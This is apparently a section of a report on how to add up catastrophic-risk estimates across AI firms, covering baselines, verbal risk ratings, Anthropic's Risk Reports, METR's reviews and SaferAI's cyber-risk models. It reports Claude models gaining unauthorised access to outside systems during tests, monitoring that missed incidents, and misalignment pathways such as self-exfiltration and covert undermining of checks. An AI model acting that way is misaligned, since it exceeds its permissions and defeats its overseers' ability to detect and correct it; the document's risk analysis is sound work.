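An estimate for a single model most closely matches how developers run their tests, but it misses much of what determines the danger. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess whole AI systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model, because these affect what the model can do. An estimate for each deployment captures such differences and would, for example, separate Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2.

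For a total across firms, the company is the better unit. Its figure should cover all the models it has trained and every way people can reach them, including internal use, downloads and stolen copies. The Californian definition gives some support for this approach, since it covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. The analyst can still build this figure from estimates for separate deployments, as long as an attack that involved two of them counts only once.

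Companies also build on one another's models, and Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list these dependencies. If one firm adapts and sells another's model, both firms might include it in their estimates, or neither might. A simple rule is to assign the risk to the firm that trained the original model and note the adapted version separately. This rule is arbitrary and could be unfair to the original developer if the second firm removed the safeguards, but it prevents double counting.

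The estimate should also be for residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards working as they actually do. The public is exposed to models with their safeguards on, except where attackers steal or alter them. Adding the risks before safeguards would describe a world in which every company had switched off its safeguards at once. Risk before safeguards is still useful because it depends less on disputed claims about filters and monitoring, corresponds more directly to most capability thresholds, and shows how much would go wrong if the safeguards failed. Analysts would do well to keep both figures for each firm and add only the residual ones.

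### The world used for comparison

Ziosi and colleagues found that firms compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Comparing it with competitors' models produces the near-zero estimates described earlier, and a formula shows why.

Let *v*(S) be the yearly probability of the reference event when the models of the firms in group S are available. Firm A can calculate its contribution in two ways:

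- against rivals' models: *v*(all firms) − *v*(all firms except A)
- against a world without AI: *v*(A alone) − *v*(no firms)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly probability of the event is 0.2 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent once at least one capable model is available. Five firms offer equally useful models, and further models make no difference. Each firm adds nothing if the baseline is a world where its rivals' models are available, since attackers would use one of those. If the baseline is a world without AI, each firm adds 0.4 percentage points, and the five together also add 0.4 points.

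Adding up either set of estimates gives the wrong answer. The comparison with rivals gives a total of zero, and the comparison with a world without AI gives 2 points, which is five times too high because the firms' contributions overlap. An analyst can correct the second total with evidence about the overlap, but not the first, because all five estimates would still be zero even if AI had raised the yearly probability to 60 per cent.

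Some frameworks allow comparison with rivals, as Meta's did with the word "uniquely". OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable protections. One condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But once the rival's model is available, that increase may well be small, so the condition is easier to meet than if risk were measured against a world without either model.

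This approach is defensible because a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what its own decision will change, and withholding a model that adds no risk would protect nobody. European transport regulators use a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That works well when society has already judged the existing system acceptable, but there is no such agreed starting point for frontier AI.

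American law offers a better approach. The definition shared by California and New York excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.) A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model adds little risk. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not set the baseline for a model that carries out an attack itself, but the same principle can be extended to that case.

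A world without AI is hypothetical, which makes its risk hard to estimate. With a fixed year, such as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the analyst can use real records of attacks and available tools. But laboratory equipment, software and defences have all changed since then, so AI alone does not explain the difference in risk between 2021 and today. A fixed year is therefore best used as evidence of what the present would be like without AI. Removing AI would also remove the help it gives defenders, so a firm's net contribution to risk could in principle be negative.

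The background must also leave out comparable models from companies outside the study. If one of these companies offers a capable model for anyone to download, and the analyst counts that model as part of the background, every firm in the study will again appear to add very little risk. Such a company should be on the list of firms even if it publishes no framework.

These choices give a specification that an analyst could send to every firm:

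| Choice | Common setting |
|---|---|
| Severity | A single incident that kills more than 50 people, with a separate estimate for more than a million |
| Other harms | A separate total for property losses above $1 billion, and no conversion of rights violations |
| Period | Harm that occurs during one named year |
| Unit | All of a company's models, including older, internal, downloaded and stolen ones |
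| Safeguards | As they actually work during that year |
| Comparison | The same year without comparable AI models from any developer |

### Public estimates that look comparable

Well-known people in AI often give probabilities of disaster, but these cannot simply go into the calculation, even when companies publish none of their own, as two estimates from Anthropic show.

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they would go "really, really well". He did not specify a death toll or a period. The two figures add up to 100 per cent and leave no room for a middling future, so "really badly" may cover a wide range of outcomes.

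Later accounts made the estimate look more precise. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to include misuse, runaway AI and threats to the systems that society depends on. A year after the interview, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept Amodei's wording but set the 25 per cent beside other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, so a reader could easily conclude that his figure was also for extinction. In February 2026 Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent for catastrophic harm if AI is not properly regulated, according to the OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026). His earlier answer did not include that condition.

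Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, was much more specific in September 2026, giving both a clear event and a period. He wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Assuming a constant rate, this implies a risk of at least 1.05 per cent a year.

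But a constant rate doesn't fit Hubinger's views well. He considers the risk from existing models low and is worried about much more capable systems that could improve themselves. Most of his 10 per cent must therefore fall in later years, and 1.05 per cent is probably far too high for the next twelve months. Maxwell's article also adds a condition to the estimate, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the post.

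We cannot tell from their figures whether Amodei or Hubinger is more worried. Amodei's is two and a half times as high, but he could believe that extinction is very unlikely and that other kinds of disaster make up most of his 25 per cent. He also gives no period, so we cannot convert his figure into a yearly one. Over ten years, it would be about 2.8 per cent a year, and over fifty, about 0.6 per cent. Even close colleagues describe different events. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which is broader than Hubinger's event.

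Both estimates also concern AI in general. Hubinger works at Anthropic, but his 10 per cent covers disasters caused by any developer. If a researcher at OpenAI gave the same figure for the same event, the two would agree that the total risk was above 10 per cent. Adding their answers to get 20 per cent would count the same disasters twice.

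## Turning verbal ratings and levels into numerical ranges

The easiest way to get a probability from a firm that publishes only verbal ratings is to write a key that gives each rating a numerical range. An analyst might decide that "very low" means a yearly probability of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, "low" 0.1 to 1 per cent and "medium" 1 to 10 per cent. The analyst then looks up each firm's rating and adds the lower ends of the ranges together, then the upper ends. This needs no access to the firms and no model of how an attack would unfold. But the key may not match what the firms meant, because they did not write it.

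### Why ranks cannot be added

Ratings can't be added without the key, because they only put risks in order and don't show how much larger one is than another. If low, medium and high are scored as 1, 2 and 3, two low risks equal one medium risk, but if they are scored as 1, 10 and 100, which keeps the same order, it takes ten.

Suppose two firms rated "low" each have a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent, and a third firm, rated "medium", has a risk of 1.2 per cent. The two low risks add up to about 1.6 per cent, more than the medium one. If each low risk were 0.2 per cent instead, the labels would be the same, but the two would add up to 0.4 per cent, a third of the medium risk.

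A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. The European code of practice accepts such a matrix as a risk estimate. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

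For example, suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 1 per cent and severity at 1,000 deaths, and rates a risk "low" if it is below both lines and "medium" if it is above one of them. A 0.9 per cent chance of 900 deaths is then low and a 1.1 per cent chance of 10 deaths is medium, but the low risk has an expected loss of 8.1 lives, over 70 times the medium risk's 0.11.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe harms are less likely. Matrices can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks from AI probably follow this pattern, since a billion-dollar fraud is presumably much more likely than an engineered pandemic.

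### How people read probability words

Even a careful key depends on the analyst and the firm using words in the same way, and readings can differ widely. In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later headed the office, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their figures ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

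In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixing the meaning of each phrase in advance. "Probable" would mean 75 per cent, give or take about 12 points, "probably not" would mean 30 per cent, give or take about 10, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7 per cent, give or take about 5. Some of his colleagues thought such numbers gave a false impression of precision. But the vague phrase had only hidden the estimators' disagreement, without making their estimates more honest.

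The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes a key that defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent, "unlikely" as below 33 per cent and "very unlikely" as below 10 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probabilities they thought the authors intended. The answers varied widely and were generally too close to 50 per cent. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers did better when each sentence gave the numerical range next to the word.

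This means a lay reader's guess is likely to be too high for low risks. The meaning of a word also depends on what it describes. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people attach higher numbers to the same expression when the event is common. "Unlikely" could therefore mean a smaller probability in a sentence about a global catastrophe than in one about a model's hidden abilities, even if the same person wrote both.

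Borrowing one of these scales would not solve the problem, because neither has terms that distinguish between very small probabilities. The lowest term on the climate panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent, so it applies to a catastrophe with a one in 200 chance as well as one with a one in two million chance. Kent's lowest term above "impossible" is centred on 7 per cent. The choice of source also matters, since a ceiling for "very low" taken from the climate panel's "very unlikely" would be 100,000 times as high as one taken from the British nuclear industry's one-in-a-million line.

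### Anthropic's ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good test of the method because they give both ratings and the arguments behind them. The February edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models inside an organisation and for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

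The company then summed up the risks as low for all four. "Low" therefore refers both to one step on Anthropic's scale and to a group of several steps. Readers also have to guess how much higher "very low but not negligible" is than "very low".

A key for converting verbal ratings into numerical ranges would have to define the event being rated as well as the rating word. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly not in the sense of laws like California's. The February ratings are therefore of little use for estimating the probability of an incident with 51 deaths.

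The sabotage rating is even less directly tied to a single harm. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 per cent of its existing level. If that likelihood were 2 per cent, such sabotage would add at least one percentage point. The rating doesn't give the probability of the sabotage or of the later catastrophe, and an analyst would need both.

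Anthropic also separates marginal risk, which is the risk added beyond what other developers' systems already pose, from "absolute" risk, which is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The summary table gives one rating per threat without labeling it marginal or absolute.

If five firms each published an absolute rating in this sense, each rating would already cover the entire industry. Adding them would repeat the mistake of adding two researchers' estimates of the total risk from AI, and something closer to an average would make more sense. Adding marginal ratings would again give a total near zero, as comparisons with rivals do.

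### The misalignment argument of August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks easier to convert, because Anthropic sets out its case on misalignment almost as a calculation. The total is the expected catastrophic harm that mitigation fails to prevent. For misalignment that arises by itself and acts through the pathways Anthropic examined, the company divides this total into three parts, and each part is a product:

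risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

One part covers misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Another covers unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning it appears across a broad range of inputs and should show up in testing. The last covers unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context and arises in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

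If Anthropic had put numbers into the formula, an outsider could have checked the result and changed any figure that looked wrong. It used words instead. The company argues that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four arguments:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is "unlikely".
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
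- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training used for these particular models produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it "unlikely".

Whether these four arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 35 per cent, and that each figure is what someone who started at even odds would conclude from that argument alone. If the arguments were fully independent, multiplying their odds (1 to 4 twice and 7 to 13 twice) would give a probability of about 1.8 per cent. If they all rested on the same evidence, the probability would be 20 per cent, the lowest figure that any one of them gives, which is about eleven times as high.

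The arguments are not independent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine the company's checks without leaving signs. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The chance that it is false therefore limits how low the total can be. If that chance were 10 per cent, and the models would then have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, this route alone would contribute 0.2 per cent.

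The section on definitions does not define the words as probabilities. It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Other definitions separate known from unknown misalignment, or accidental from deliberately engineered misalignment. These distinctions are useful, but they describe kinds of misalignment rather than how likely it is. Mowshowitz welcomes the definitions but calls the conclusion "kind of vibey", and does not think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk.

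Anthropic's structure allows one check that needs no numbers, because a total cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall risk must be at least "low", as Mowshowitz observes, unless the company uses the word more loosely for the part than for the whole. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", but said that it chose this rating out of caution and that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

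Dividing a risk into parts can also make it look smaller. Anthropic examines eight pathways that could lead from misalignment to catastrophe, including poisoned training data and a model that copies itself out of the company's control. Suppose each had a yearly probability of 0.08 per cent (a hypothetical figure, not Anthropic's). Each would be "very low" on the key at the start of this section, but together they would come to about 0.64 per cent, which is "low".

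### What moved the rating

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. Two weeks before the report appeared, the company had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

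None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. They mattered more as evidence of how well Anthropic can detect bad behavior by its models. Its case depends heavily on the idea that it would notice such behavior, but it found the first three incidents only in a retrospective scan of some 141,000 transcripts, and that scan missed the fourth. Mowshowitz reasonably asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse.

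The stated reason for the higher rating was increased uncertainty. An analyst who moved Anthropic from the "very low" band to the "low" band would be assuming that its best estimate had risen about tenfold, but the company may have kept much the same estimate and become less confident in it. A numerical range could have shown this by widening around the same figure, while a one-word rating cannot distinguish it from a higher estimate.

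The two ratings also cover different models and threats. The February rating was mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, and the August rating for the more capable Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. The February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. The rating therefore rose even though the threat was defined more narrowly in this respect.

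Some of the increase came before the label changed. In April, Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". An analyst who always converts the same label to the same numbers would have recorded no change in April and a tenfold jump in August, although the risk may have grown more steadily.

Firms can also revise past ratings. In the biological weapons section of its August report, Anthropic retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". Any total that had used the original rating would have been too low from the start, however good the key was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a different disclosure in the report, that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on conversations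 with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the August misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

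METR's agreement supports the rating but doesn't help much with converting it into a numerical range, because two people can both call a risk "low" when one has 0.01 per cent in mind and the other 1 per cent. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium". He may think a catastrophe is more likely than METR does, or he may only use the words differently.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The risk could still have been very low, but an analyst would have had little reason to assign it a narrow range near zero.

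By November, METR had much better access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, a key that gave every model past a threshold a high probability of catastrophe would overstate their risk.

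The August report, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that Anthropic has no consensus on a specific likelihood. The key therefore cannot recover an agreed figure. An analyst can choose a range wide enough to cover the disagreement, but only by guessing how large the disagreement is.

### Levels that have a probability and levels that do not

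Numbered levels can be defined to have exact numerical meanings. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines its safety integrity levels (SILs) this way. Each level sets a range for how often a safety function, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, may fail dangerously.

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or continuous use) |
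|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

These ranges are for the failure of a safeguard, so an engineer still needs to know how often the plant will need it. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years on average, and the shutdown system meets SIL 2, the yearly probability of an accident is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Engineers could add this probability to those for other reactors.

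By contrast, the guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health prescribe the precautions a laboratory should take at each of four biosafety levels. They assign no probability of escape to any level. Level 3 adds, among other things, inward airflow and tighter control of access. At level 4, staff work in air-supplied suits or handle the material in sealed cabinets.

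Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels. That was a sensible precedent for choosing precautions, but it makes ASLs a poor source of probabilities. A higher biosafety level means stronger precautions around a more dangerous organism, so the remaining risk could be higher or lower than at the level below. Likewise, a model under ASL-3 protections could pose more or less risk than a weaker model under ASL-2. A higher safety integrity level (SIL), by contrast, always means a lower permitted chance of failure.

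AI developers could set a numerical limit on how often a safeguard fails, as SILs do, but showing that they had met it would be much harder. Attackers look for the weakest part of an AI model's safeguards, whereas reactor faults are not aimed at the weakest part of the shutdown system. IEC 61508 itself uses failure rates mainly for random hardware faults. For faults in software design, which are closer to the problems of AI, it prescribes development and testing techniques for each level, much as biosafety levels prescribe laboratory practices.

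### Bands a factor of ten wide

It is better to choose the numbers before the labels. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. An assessor starts from features of the AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and works out how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor then uses reference scales to place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

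The top of each likelihood band is about ten times the bottom. This width suits the evidence, because an expert may be fairly confident that the answer is between 0.1 and 1 per cent without having a good reason to choose 0.3 per cent over 0.4 per cent. Critics can also say exactly where they disagree with a band, which is harder to do with an adjective. Choosing the band is still a judgement, and dividing the scale neatly doesn't make that judgement more accurate.

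Suppose five firms each fall in the band from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year for the same reference event. Before any correction for overlap, the lower ends add up to 0.5 per cent and the upper ends to 5 per cent. The total is therefore uncertain by the same factor of ten as each firm's figure.

If an analyst adds midpoints to narrow this range, the total depends on which midpoint they use. The ordinary midpoint of each band is 0.55 per cent, which gives a total of 2.75 per cent. The geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the band's two ends, is about 0.32 per cent and gives a total of about 1.6 per cent.

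The full range of 0.5 to 5 per cent is the safer one to report, because the errors in the five firms' figures are probably shared. If the analyst has misread what "low" means, or has underestimated what attackers can do, all five figures will be wrong in the same direction. A narrower range would be justified if the firms' true figures were independent, since all five would then be unlikely to be at the top of their bands. If each were also equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the sum would be between about 1 and 3 per cent nine times out of ten.

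A range that wide is useful when the decision would be the same at both ends. If a government set a limit of 10 per cent a year for the event, the industry would be below it at both ends. If the limit were 0.05 per cent, the industry would be above it at both ends, even if the firms' risks overlapped completely, because the total could not be lower than the 0.1 per cent from a single firm. A limit of 2 per cent would fall inside the range, so the analyst would need a more precise method.

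Wide bands can also show where that extra precision would matter most. Suppose one firm is in the 1 to 10 per cent band and four others are each in the 0.01 to 0.1 per cent band. The simple sum runs from 1.04 to 10.4 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the first firm. Halving the uncertainty about the other four would barely change the total, so the analyst should spend the available time on the first firm.

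## Calculating the probability of harm from a model of the risk pathway

The analyst can try to narrow the range for the firm that accounts for most of the total by calculating the risk from its causes. Many links in a risk pathway are easier to estimate than the catastrophe at the end of it. Security companies know roughly how often criminals break into networks, and researchers can test whether a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory, while nobody has records of AI-assisted pandemics. However, an error in any link affects the result, and so does leaving one out.

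SaferAI, whose researchers took part in scoring the firms' frameworks, has developed this approach furthest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, several of whose steps are borrowed from nuclear safety.

### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly risk

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories SaferAI uses for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. The analyst drops the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and keeps those that are common or that AI should help most with.

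The second step is to turn each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate. For deliberate misuse there are four:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI can separately change the number of attackers, how often each one tries, and the probability that an attempt succeeds. An easier attack may attract new people, and automation may let each attacker try more often. The analyst usually divides the probability of success into stages, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. If an attacker must complete every stage, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. If either of two methods would be enough, the analyst calculates the probability that at least one works.

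Adding stages does not always improve the model. Narrow stages are easier to match with evidence, but a list of them can leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for.

The third step is to set a baseline by estimating the value of every quantity without AI. For cyberattacks, the analyst can use incident records and case studies, then ask a specialist to review the figures. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

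A baseline for biological weapons is much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no database of biological attacks to match the decades of records on software flaws and data breaches, so experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. The lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues note, but the limit is loose. Even if thirty years had passed without an attack of the relevant size, the yearly probability could still have been 9.5 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of no attack in thirty years.

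Next, the analyst picks indicators of what a model can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. A benchmark is suitable only if the best models still fail many of its tasks and the tasks can be ranked by difficulty.

The fifth step converts benchmark scores into uplift. No data link the two directly, so SaferAI asks experts to imagine that attackers have a model that can solve tasks only up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate the value each quantity would then take. The experts do this for about five levels of difficulty. They estimate alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between those two. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

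Finally, the analyst combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, drawing more likely values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, and the results give a probability for each level of total harm. SaferAI takes all the values in a given round from the same expert, so that one expert's pessimistic estimates are not mixed with another's optimistic ones.

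### An invented example

The four quantities multiply to an expected loss, but an analyst who wants to add risks across firms needs the probability of the reference event. One way to get it is to count an attempt as successful only if it kills more than 50 people. The formula for converting periods then gives the yearly probability, with *N* independent attempts in place of years and *p* as each attempt's chance of success:

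P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose twenty groups each attempt a biological attack on this scale five times a year, for a total of 100 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.00002 probability of success without AI and a 0.0001 probability with the help of one firm's model. All these figures are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 − 0.99998^100 | About 0.2 per cent |
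| The model helps every attempt | 1 − 0.9999^100 | About 1.0 per cent |
| Safeguards deny help to half the attempts | 1 − (0.9999^50 × 0.99998^50) | About 0.6 per cent |

The model adds 0.8 percentage points of risk before safeguards and 0.4 after. The safeguards halve this added risk but not the total, because groups that get no help from the model can still succeed. The 0.4 points are the firm's residual contribution, which is the figure to add across firms. This assumes that groups this firm turns away don't get the same help from another firm.

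The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of success. If the prospect of AI help attracted another 100 attempts a year, the probability of harm without safeguards would be about 2 per cent. A firm that tested only whether its model makes attackers more successful would miss half of that probability.

The figure to add across firms is the average probability from the simulation, not the product of everyone's best guesses. Suppose the experts in the example think that 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 are equally likely values for the chance of success with AI. The yearly probability is then 0.1, 1.0 or 9.5 per cent, which gives a middle value of 1.0 per cent but an average of 3.5 per cent. If each firm reported its middle value, the sum could be far too low.

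### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures harm in dollars and takes the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

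The study compares three situations. In the first, attackers have no useful AI. In the second, they have the best models of autumn 2025, which solved about 55 per cent of Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench tasks. In the third, they have a model that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the 2025 models than without AI, and significantly higher still with the stronger model. Expected losses from phishing by amateurs increased the most with the 2025 models. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they did.

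The 2025 models appeared to reduce the risk in the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The stated reason is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the estimators also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the attack itself is unchanged. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that AI hindered attackers.

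SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for these estimates, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

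Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each stage were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large, despite the close agreement on the stages.

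The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable model. This can't be right, because the instructions said that the more capable model could also do all the easier tasks. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. But the humans' total rose steadily with the model's ability.

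Murray and colleagues seem right to advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The results are better suited to deciding which defences to improve first, as they also suggest. The figures are now out of date, because OpenAI's Astra has since reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, and the study's strongest setting is probably closer to reality than its 2025 setting.

The cyber study assumes that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined people can usually get past the safeguards. Its results are therefore risks before safeguards. To convert them to residual risks, an analyst would also need to estimate how often attackers get the help they want (one half in the invented example).

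### Networks built around a risk threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* works in the opposite direction, starting with the level of risk that society should not tolerate and then working out which conditions would make it likely that the risk has reached that level. It does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. When new evidence arrives about one variable, the network recalculates the probabilities of the others.

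A very small network shows how this works (again with invented figures). Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, the chance that phishing has crossed the threshold is 40 per cent, and if it can't, the chance is 5 per cent. The overall probability is:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5 per cent

The model then passes a test that 90 per cent of models with the ability would pass, but only 20 per cent of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability rises from 30 to about 66 per cent. The probability that phishing has crossed the threshold rises to about 28 per cent.

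The white paper's case study is also about phishing. Its candidate variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to each victim, how much of the work is automated and how many attacks there are. In one experiment, a fully automated system got 54 per cent of its targets to click a link, as many as human experts did, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Data on the number of attacks are harder to use. An industry group recorded about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as five years earlier, but AI accounts for only part of the rise, and the size of that part is unknown. The case study shows how to choose the variables but does not calculate a final probability.

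SaferAI's method also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, so the two methods differ mainly in what they represent. According to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, SaferAI's method follows a particular attack in detail, so it can show which stage holds attackers back and how much a successful attack would cost. They consider the threshold network better at representing causes that interact, including the defenders' countermeasures.

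*Toward Risk Thresholds* also argues that a Bayesian network works better with scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which typically needs historical records. This is less of an advantage over SaferAI's method, which runs its simulations on ranges that experts provide. Both methods depend on judgement where records are lacking.

Large networks can require many probabilities. A variable with two possible states needs 32 probabilities in its table if it has five two-state causes, and 1,024 if it has ten. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so it's hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

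SaferAI's method comes closer to producing the kind of number needed for a total across firms. The white paper's sample threshold concerns whether AI has shifted attackers' methods so far that defenders can't keep up, or has changed the threat rapidly or dramatically. A 28 per cent probability that this has happened does not mean a 28 per cent probability of a deadly attack within a year. An analyst could solve this by putting the reference event at the end of the network, but would then need to estimate attempts and damage much as SaferAI does.

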